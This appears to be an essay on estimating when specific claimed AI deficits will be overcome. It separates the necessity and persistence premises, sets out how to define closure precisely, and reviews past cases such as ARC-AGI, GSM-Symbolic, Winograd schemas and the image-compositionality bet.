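# Estimating the Odds That a Named AI Deficit Will Be Fixed by a Given Date

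## The argument from a missing ability and its two premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Researchers disagree by decades about when anyone will build one. Those who expect a long wait often point to something that people can do and current AI systems cannot, and infer that AGI will not arrive until AI systems can do it too. A *named deficit* is an ability that critics say current systems lack. A *missing-ingredient argument* concludes that an outcome is far off because it requires an ability that AI lacks. The outcome is usually AGI, but it can be narrower, such as the automation of AI research.

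Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, offers a clear example. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Bouchard argues that enlarging existing models will not produce AGI and that researchers must first solve six problems in basic AI research:

- Hierarchical planning means handling tasks nested inside other tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat.
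- Continual learning means learning that goes on after a system enters use.
- Learning from video is hard, on Bouchard's account, because text comes in discrete units that a model can rank by probability, while a single pixel means almost nothing.
- Data efficiency means learning from few examples. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 971,000 human games and then 60,000 years of play against itself.
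- Generalization means coping with situations that the training data hardly covered.
- Reliability means getting from 90% correct to something like 99.999%, where people already are on some tasks.

Bouchard concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, but declines to guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

### Language models, weights and context

Most missing-ingredient arguments today concern language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input.

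The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They then release the model, which uses its weights to answer questions but ordinarily does not change them in doing so.

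When answering, the model can draw on what training left in its weights and on the text in its context window. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares the window to a working memory. It holds the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the answer in progress. The largest Claude models have room for a million tokens, or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Each new conversation starts with a fresh window. Software can carry some information, such as a user's preferences, into the next session by having the model write notes and inserting them at the start, which changes the context but not the weights.

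The complaint about continual learning is based on this fact. But developers occasionally retrain released models on newer material, so a product can improve over a year even though the underlying model learns nothing from any single conversation.

### The two premises

Written out in steps, with X for the missing ability, O for the outcome and T for a date, the argument runs:

1. Current AI systems lack X.
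2. O cannot happen until an AI system has X.
3. No AI system will have X by T.
4. Therefore O will not happen by T.

Step 2 is the *necessity premise* and step 3 is the *persistence premise*. Together they entail the conclusion without step 1, which serves only as evidence, mostly for the persistence premise. Yet most of the effort in essays of this kind goes into step 1, probably because it is easier to demonstrate that a system fails a puzzle today than that it will still fail in 2032.

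Some people accept one premise without the other. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the invention of language models, or even of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks). It still gives that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The figure comes from a rule of thumb about waiting times that is open to dispute, but that dispute is about the persistence premise, since the essay has conceded the other one.

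Experts who agree that current methods fall short of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, groups together experts who think that current methods need significant further innovation to yield AGI. Some of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a member of this group, holds that language models of the present type cannot reach human-level intelligence, which is about as strong a necessity premise as anyone defends. Yet in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a chance that it would take much longer.

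A person can also accept persistence and reject necessity. Models might keep learning poorly from experience for twenty years, and companies might still automate a lot of office work by using long context windows and good notes. Such a *workaround* produces the outcome without the missing ability.

How plausible a workaround looks depends heavily on what O is. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another forum essay, defines general intelligence as learning fast, which makes the necessity premise true by definition for AGI. That doesn't show that fast learning is necessary for automating research or building dangerous weapons, the outcomes that many readers of AGI forecasts worry about. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined.

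If AGI requires all six abilities on Bouchard's list, the lack of any one of them at the date in question is enough to block it, so a long list strengthens the argument. But anyone making the argument has to show that each ability is necessary. Learning from video, for example, may matter a great deal for a household robot and very little for a system that proves theorems.

### What a present failure shows

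A failed test shows that a system lacks an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. Further failed tests will not show whether an outcome requires that ability, because that depends on the outcome. Turing (1950) listed examples of the claim that no one would ever make a machine do X, including learning from experience, using words properly, and enjoying strawberries and cream. Machines did lack the ability to enjoy strawberries and cream, but few outcomes required it, though Turing allowed that its absence might contribute to other disabilities, such as a difficulty in making friends.

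Turing also explained why people expect such failures to last. They have seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes and useless for anything else, and they conclude that all machines must be this way. He attributed many of the limits to the small storage capacity of the machines of his day. People had observed these limits correctly but were wrong to extend them to machines in general, because they had seen only machines with tiny memories.

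A recent case shows how quickly the evidence about a missing ability can change. Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. In an obfuscated version, researchers replace the ordinary words with misleading or meaningless ones, so that a model cannot rely on similar puzzles from its training text. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum essay of June 2024, treated the failure of language models on the obfuscated puzzles as some of the best evidence that they might be incapable of general reasoning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam et al., 2024) reports results for a range of language models on 600 obfuscated puzzles. The best score was 5 correct without a worked example and 26 with one.

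The same paper, published in September 2024, also tested OpenAI's new o1-preview model, which solved 52.8% of the obfuscated puzzles and 97.8% of the plain ones. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a follow-up to the June essay, therefore raised from 65% to 80% the estimated probability that existing methods, with tools and supporting software, would lead to original AI research.

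One may reasonably object that 52.8% is not mastery, and that a block puzzle is far from the nested planning Bouchard has in mind. Both objections concern where to set the standard, which must be decided before the results come in. *Closure* is the point at which a system meets a standard, fixed in advance, for having the ability. With the standard set at 50% on obfuscated Blocksworld, closure came about three months after the June essay, but o1-preview did not reach a standard of 95%.

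One quick reversal also doesn't show that deficits in general close quickly. The June essay records a mistake in the other direction. In 2023 many people expected programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran a language model in a loop and let it set its own subtasks, to produce effective autonomous agents. A year later the results were underwhelming. Useful agents arrived later than these people expected, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues described them as increasingly common across industries. Impressive demonstrations and embarrassing failures are both weak guides to timing unless they are combined with other facts, such as how long the deficit has lasted, how hard people have tried to fix it, and whether scores are moving.

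### Three routes to closure

The June 2024 essay covers three questions in a useful order: whether the limitation is real, whether scaling will fix it, and, if not, whether tools and supporting software will. Ordinary new research is a third way, besides scaling and tools, that a deficit might be fixed without a major breakthrough.

*Scaling* means using more computing power or data with known methods, either in training or when the model answers. Larger language models, for example, did better than smaller ones on the plain version of Blocksworld. *Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it to get strong results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that language models handled badly, by pairing the model GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. *Modest research* means new techniques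 of the size that laboratories routinely produce within a year or two, short of a new paradigm. A good example is training models to write out their reasoning steps before they answer.

In practice the routes overlap. OpenAI trained o1-preview in a new way, which is research, and the model also uses far more computation on each answer than its predecessors did, which is scaling. The follow-up essay concedes that this makes the comparison with earlier models somewhat uneven. Commenters on it disagreed about how much of the gain came from the base model and how much from the additional training, and OpenAI had not published enough to settle this.

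More fundamentally, credit is hard to divide between research and scaling because the value of a new design can depend on how much computing power is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much computation networks of several designs and sizes needed to reach a given accuracy. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that the transformer displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lenient accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used. The experiments involved small networks, with under 30 million parameters, and the paper's figures for large models are extrapolations. Still, if the pattern holds, research and scaling multiply each other's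 effects, and credit for an advance that depends on both can't be neatly split between them.

Ruling out one route therefore settles little in a forecast. Even if Bouchard is right that scaling alone will never deliver continual learning, the persistence premise holds only if scaling, scaffolding, modest research and all their combinations fail to deliver it by the date in question, and no larger breakthrough does so either.

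The same scaffolding software can bear on either premise, depending on the standard for continual learning. If the standard allows external notes, a model that improves at a job by keeping good notes no longer has the deficit. If the standard requires changes to the weights, the deficit remains, but the notes may be a workaround, which would weaken the necessity premise instead. Either standard is defensible, but counting the same notes against both premises is a mistake.

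### Why the question needs a date and a probability

Two forecasters who both say that a deficit will not close soon can hold very different beliefs. At the end of 2026, one might mean a 10% chance of closure by the end of 2028, and the other a 10% chance by the end of 2045. If the chance per year stays constant, the first forecast implies about a 5% chance each year and roughly a 63% chance by the end of 2045, compared with the second forecaster's 10%. That difference matters to anyone planning a career or a law around the answer.

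A forecast date is of little use unless the event is defined exactly. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, the median year was 2116. That is 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two events for the same thing. Sarma and colleagues also note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

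Bouchard objects to this approach, arguing that progress in basic science has no reliable precedents to extrapolate from and that forcing an unclear concept into a number too early produces false rigour. The warning about bad measures deserves respect. But "very unlikely within five to ten years" is already a probability with a date, and a reader has to guess whether it means 2% or 15%. A forecaster who gives a range instead, say 3% to 15% by the end of 2031, claims no more knowledge and lets other people see what they are disagreeing with. The 25% from Astral Codex Ten would count as "unlikely" in ordinary speech, yet few people would ignore a 25% chance of a house fire.

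The *closure probability* is the probability that a named deficit closes by a stated date. Several kinds of evidence can help estimate it: whether and how quickly deficits that critics named in the past closed, trends in test scores as models grow, mathematical results about what a given design can compute, experiments that give a model tools or more time to think, and estimates of how much new research the fix would take. Expert surveys and prediction markets can also provide figures if they cover the deficit itself and not only AGI.

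## Stating a deficit so that its closure can be observed

A forecaster cannot check in 2028 whether "AI systems cannot reason" has become false, because two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it reasoned. Turning the phrase into a forecastable question requires choosing the task, the success rate, the cost limit, the people to compare the system with, the tools it may use, and the date. Each choice can change the probability substantially.

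ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out how to play and what the goal is by acting, without instructions. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system took and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The best model scored 0.5% at launch.

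### The six choices

Naming a test does not fully specify the task. Twenty-five of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and the foundation keeps 110 harder ones private. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones that the foundation uses to test commercial models. That same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a near-perfect score on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They changed only the harness, the scaffolding that connects a model to a test. They also reran weak games with a second model and kept the better result.

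The required success rate matters most when systems are partway there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that a later OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the private games with the foundation's Standard harness. That score closes the deficit if the standard is 50%, but not if it is 85%. Because the scoring squares action efficiency, a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would also score 62.7%, so the remaining gap may be smaller than it looks.

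A cost limit can determine whether a deficit counts as closed. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the series, within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by the tests' designer, François Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024). By a standard of 85%, the deficit had closed only if the cost limit was ignored. Such limits may not matter for long, though, since the cost of a leading model's attempt at one of these puzzles fell from roughly $4,500 to $12 within about a year.

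"As well as a person" does not specify which person. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one, not that any one tester finished them all. Its baseline for a level is roughly the median performance among the testers who completed it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% therefore probably beats the average tester, though it is well below the official baseline of 100%.

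Rules about tools have had the largest effect. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. What the foundation calls a Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter.

Banning or allowing all tools would be too crude. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, excludes harnesses made for the test but allows general settings that every customer can use. The foundation's early trials support his position. One hand-built harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

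The question also needs a deadline, because the answer can change within months. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 game runs that explained why two leading models scored below 1%. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score. A question about whether a model would reach 85% with general-purpose settings would have resolved "no" with a 30 June deadline and "yes" with a 31 December deadline. The question should also specify whose measurement counts, since Zeng and colleagues reported their own result and the foundation had not verified it.

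Adding a condition can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, because any system that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some system will score 50% on a new test by a certain date, using any general tools and at any cost. If the system would also reach 85% in two-thirds of those cases, the probability falls to 40%. If it would do so without provider-specific memory in half of the remaining cases, the probability falls to 20%, and if it would cost less than $10,000 in half of those, to 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a sceptic and an optimist can disagree about "reasoning" when the sceptic may be thinking of the strictest version of the question and the optimist of the loosest.

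A complete question might read: by 30 June 2027, will ARC Prize report a score of at least 85% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games it uses for commercial models, measured against its own human baseline, with the Standard harness and at a cost of at most $10,000? *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the Standard-harness record in early December 2026, with 81.2%. Without the harness and cost conditions, the answer has been yes since September.

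### Four ways a deficit disappears from debate

Critics may stop mentioning a deficit for reasons that have little to do with closure:

- It was an artefact of the test. Systems already had the ability, and faulty questions or settings hid it.
- Systems saturated the test, meaning that they scored near the maximum, without gaining the ability.
- Systems acquired the ability and now do well on fresh tasks that require it.
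- A workaround made the deficit irrelevant. A language model that multiplies badly can call a calculator.

Before using a case as a precedent, a forecaster needs to know whether the deficit was fixed, was an artefact of a faulty test, or remains despite a saturated test or a workaround. An artefact is no evidence about how fast researchers fix real deficits, and neither a saturated test nor a workaround disproves the premise that the deficit persists. Simple checks help to tell these cases apart. Researchers can run the old model on a repaired test, which exposes an artefact. They can give the new model unfamiliar variants of the task, which it will fail if it has only learned the test. They can also take away the new model's tools, which will reveal a workaround.

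### An artefact: the irrelevant clause

In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of how language models handle grade-school arithmetic problems. They turned the problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers, and in one version they added a clause meant to be irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o was the best performer, but its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on that version, and some models lost up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and people still cited the result in 2026 as a fact about current systems.

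In March 2026 other researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the added clauses, so the researchers used Opus 4.6 to write new ones for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, they found almost the same drop as Apple had. They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. On those questions the drop was between zero and two percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all the models.

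In a problem about a basketball player's points, one rejected clause stated that officials had reviewed three of the player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A careful pupil might well adjust the total. An approved clause mentioned a bulk discount on orders of 50 or more, which did not apply because the order in the problem was smaller.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the researchers retested the version that was current when Apple's paper came out, and a model whose weights have not changed cannot have gained an ability since. If the retest is right, the large drop was an artefact even in 2024, and it would be a mistake to count it as a deficit that closed within 18 months.

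The retest also has weaknesses. Without the original clauses, nobody can tell how many were ambiguous, although the matching drop on the unfiltered set suggests that the two sets were similar. Opus 4.6 also judged the retest's clauses and agreed poorly with GPT-5.5. Opus kept 36% of them and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, with a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, the drop vanished under either auditor. But both auditors are language models, and they may have removed the clauses that confuse language models, whether or not those clauses would confuse a person. Having people judge Apple's own clauses could settle whether this happened.

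### A moving standard: ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle had its own rule, memorization was not supposed to help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a brute-force search through hand-written operations, while language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In the 2024 competition, which preceded o3, programs that kept training on each puzzle as they attempted it reached 53.5%.

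ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In results announced on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and the best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

The foundation switched from still puzzles to games in ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can explore, set its own goals and plan. Faisal reports that in the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. The foundation is already preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

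An optimist may see the successive ARC-AGI tests as critics shifting the goal. The foundation presented ARC-AGI-1 as a test of general intelligence that memorisation could not beat, and each time systems caught up, it produced a harder test. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". The score needed for the competition's Grand Prize stayed at 85% from 2024 to 2025, but the puzzles got harder.

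The foundation argues that the early tests failed to isolate the ability. It says developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them, until a model hardly needs to adapt to anything new. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but much weaker evidence that they account for the score. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* supports the foundation's argument in a different way. It describes a small network, trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, that solved 44% of a public set. Because the network can do nothing else, a fair part of the test evidently does not need general intelligence, though 44% is far from saturation.

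The charge of bad faith doesn't fit the record very well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called on everyone to update their intuitions about AI and announced the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in the same post. The standard has also moved in the models' favour in one respect. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard began with no harness, but by September it also reported Provider Adapter scores.

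Constantin (2026) disputes that concession in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributing the 99.9% to software. But OpenAI had already run GPT-5.6 Sol with much the same memory settings in July, and it reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games. With the foundation's own harness, the best OpenAI score on the private games rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Better memory revealed much ability that the first harness had hidden, but the newer model was also more capable. Whether that ability extends beyond games of this type is unknown. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes memorisation unlikely, but a developer could still train on large numbers of invented games in the same style.

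Both readings of the series can be partly right. "AI has not matched people on every puzzle that someone can devise" may stay true for a very long time, but it is useless as a named deficit. Each version of the test is a separate deficit with its own closure date. ARC-AGI-1 closed about five years after publication, if closure means scoring 85% with no cost limit. ARC-AGI-2 closed after 21 months under competition rules, and ARC-AGI-3 closed in less than six months with a Provider Adapter. The rules differ too much for these durations to show a trend, but someone who bet in 2019 that ARC-AGI-1 would last until 2030 would have lost, whatever the foundation did next.

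### When a passed test overstates the ability

Doubts like the foundation's apply to benchmarks, or standard tests, in general. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that high scores are poor evidence of ability on related real-world tasks. Test questions leak into training data. Developers also aim at the scores, which tends to make them worse measures, just as coaching for an IQ test raises the result but makes it a worse predictor of anything else. Few designers check whether their test predicts useful performance. In one of Fodor's examples, GPT-4 got 65% on published physics questions and 26% on freshly generated ones.

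*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. Models were told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice. Changing the numbers leaves the problem exactly as hard and, unlike adding a clause, can't mislead a careful reader. Yet GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another. The models handled control questions about the same family without such swings, so neither the arithmetic nor the wording caused the failures. The models are old by now (the newer ones include o1-mini and DeepSeek R1), so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But it shows why a reliability standard should apply to the worst variant of a task and not to the average.

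*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six current models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Two of the six hold the top places on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is in the direction Fodor predicted.

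Tests can also understate ability, as the ambiguous clauses and the forgetful harness did. Fodor's own case relies partly on a finding that irrelevant information ruins arithmetic performance, which looks less secure after the retest. A forecaster who cares about the ability and not the score can allow for both errors:

P(ability) = P(pass) × P(ability, given a pass) + P(fail) × P(ability, given a fail)

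Suppose there is an 80% chance that some system passes the test by the date, a 60% chance that a system that passes has the ability, and a 10% chance that some system has the ability if none passes. The probability that some system has the ability by the date is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%, compared with 80% for passing the test. If good results on fresh variants of the test and on real work raised the 60% to 90%, the probability would be 74%.

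## What happened to deficits named in the past

Critics have named missing abilities for as long as AI has existed, so there is a record of how long such deficits last, but the cases people remember are a biased sample of it. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 article that first ran in Vox, mentions experts who used to say that deep learning could never do programming. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls being fairly certain, around 2021, that language models would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Both stories are probably accurate, but people tell them because the predictions failed. People have little reason to retell a prediction that held up, such as one made in 2018 that household robots were a long way off.

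A fairer list needs a rule that ignores how each case turned out. The twelve cases in the table further down meet four conditions:

- An identifiable person or group said publicly, before anyone knew the outcome, that AI lacked the ability or would have it by some date.
- The claim came with a test, or was specific enough for someone else to supply one.
- The ability was not skill at a board game. Chess and Go were hard for computers, but few people thought that intelligence required them.
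- If one critic tested the same ability several times, only the first test with a usable standard counts.

The first condition excludes both of the stories above, because people told them only afterwards. The last condition excludes ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which both closed quickly.

Some bias remains in the selection of cases. If a complaint is specific enough to test, developers can also work on it, so these deficits may have closed sooner than vaguer ones would. The selection also favors cases that people still write about.

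### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that used pairs of sentences. In the best-known pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the other replaces "large" with "small." A reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer both times, so a program that relies on it gets one of the two sentences wrong. Guessing scores 50%, while people score close to 100%.

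Scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge barely moved for most of a decade. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance result came in 2018 and was only 57.1%. The best score then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The highest-scoring systems were language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems, so both scaling and modest research contributed. A forecaster who assumed that the flat scores of 2010 to 2018 would continue would have been badly wrong about 2019.

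Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, do not regard the result as a success for commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it, and they now call that assumption a mistake. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Another researcher had guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

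This is a good example of a saturated test, but weaker evidence that common sense was still missing. The paper argues convincingly that success on one narrow task cannot establish a broad ability, but that is different from measuring the ability and finding it absent. The paper also allows that the same systems would probably solve schemas on topics outside the collection. So the deficit in resolving pronouns was fixed after nine years, and the test stopped being informative about common sense in general.

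### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's retests

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. The essay lists errors by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. When the text described someone putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave Creole as the fluent language of a person who grew up in Mykonos. Marcus treated the model as an experiment in whether a system can learn to understand the world from data with almost nothing built in. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

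Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. It got five to seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and Davis, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* concludes that each published error tends to disappear in the next model, within a year or two, but grants that Marcus may still be right that something deeper is missing.

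Davis and Marcus (2022) replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning their whole set of about 80 examples instead of only the failures. GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of tests in 2020 and 50% in 2022. Some answers had got worse, and retesting only the past failures would have revealed the improvements but not these declines. For example, GPT-3's answer to how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join changed from seven, which is correct, to five.

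To estimate the size of this bias, suppose the model had not improved and had a 45% chance of answering any prompt correctly on each try. On a retest of six earlier failures, it would get 2.7 right on average and at least four right about a quarter of the time. The failed prompts were probably harder than average, which would lower both numbers. Still, 4.5 out of 6 is much weaker evidence of progress than it looks. On the other hand, Davis and Marcus marked strictly, failing one answer only because it suggested that a diner without a spoon might ask for a fork.

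*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post from March 2023, reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, answered all fifteen prompts from Alexander's essay correctly. Commenters objected that the prompts, and much discussion of them, had been online for years and were probably in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, though the check was very small.

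Marcus also made a forecast that held up well. In June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he offered to bet that with full access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day. Soon after GPT-4's release, he pointed out that it could not reliably identify the third word of a sentence. Commenters blamed the way the model divides text into tokens rather than its reasoning, but the failure was new and simple.

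The two sides also disagree about how past deficits were fixed. Marcus (2024), in *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth*, recalls predicting in 2022 that deep learning in its existing form would hit a wall and need new approaches, and says technology executives' doubts about scaling in late 2024 confirmed this. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, from February 2025, replies that the newer reasoning models are still language models, with a lot of added reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). These positions are compatible, since scaling alone may have been reaching its limits while scaling plus modest research kept fixing deficits.

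### The bet on pictures

The exchange with Marcus grew out of a dispute about images. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, could draw the objects in a description but mixed up the relations between them. Given the prompt "an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick", it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The evaluation company Surge AI compared it to a program that detects which words are present but not how they combine. The ability it lacked is called compositionality. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems, but a reader called Vitor thought a true solution might require solving AI as a whole.

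In June 2022, Alexander bet $100 that the best image model available on 1 June 2025 could handle at least three of five prompts. The model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and at least one of the ten pictures had to be correct in every detail. One prompt was a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail across a desert.

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
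| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5, or 1 of 5 | Alexander, or Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, or 4 of 5 | Alexander, or a forum user |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory far too early. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the images showed robots instead, and Alexander accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Surge AI's professional labellers did not accept the robot as a farmer or an orange basketball as red, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

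Forecasters then made the same mistake. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% that Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, would judge a model to have won by the end of 2023. One prediction market had put the chance at 62%. The Metaculus question resolved "no" after Chen ruled against both models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024).

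The deficit was probably fixed in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credits that model with four prompts out of five, based on only four pictures per prompt, while Alexander later credited it with three. The deficit was clearly fixed by June 2025, when Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that GPT-4o got every prompt right at the first attempt. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander. Vitor was too pessimistic, but the forecast of "a few months" was too early by about two years.

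In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won but argued that five prompts published three years earlier prove little, since developers can train a model on any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had already reported a similar failure on a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

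### Original mathematics

In March 2025 Carlini listed four things that a sceptic might think language models could never do: learn from a handful of examples, produce anything better than their training data, reason beyond a fixed number of steps, and create new knowledge. Carlini thought the sceptic was already partly wrong about the first three. For instance, models trained on the chess games of weak players had learned to play better than any of those players. Carlini called new knowledge "maybe the last barrier" but found it hard to define, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

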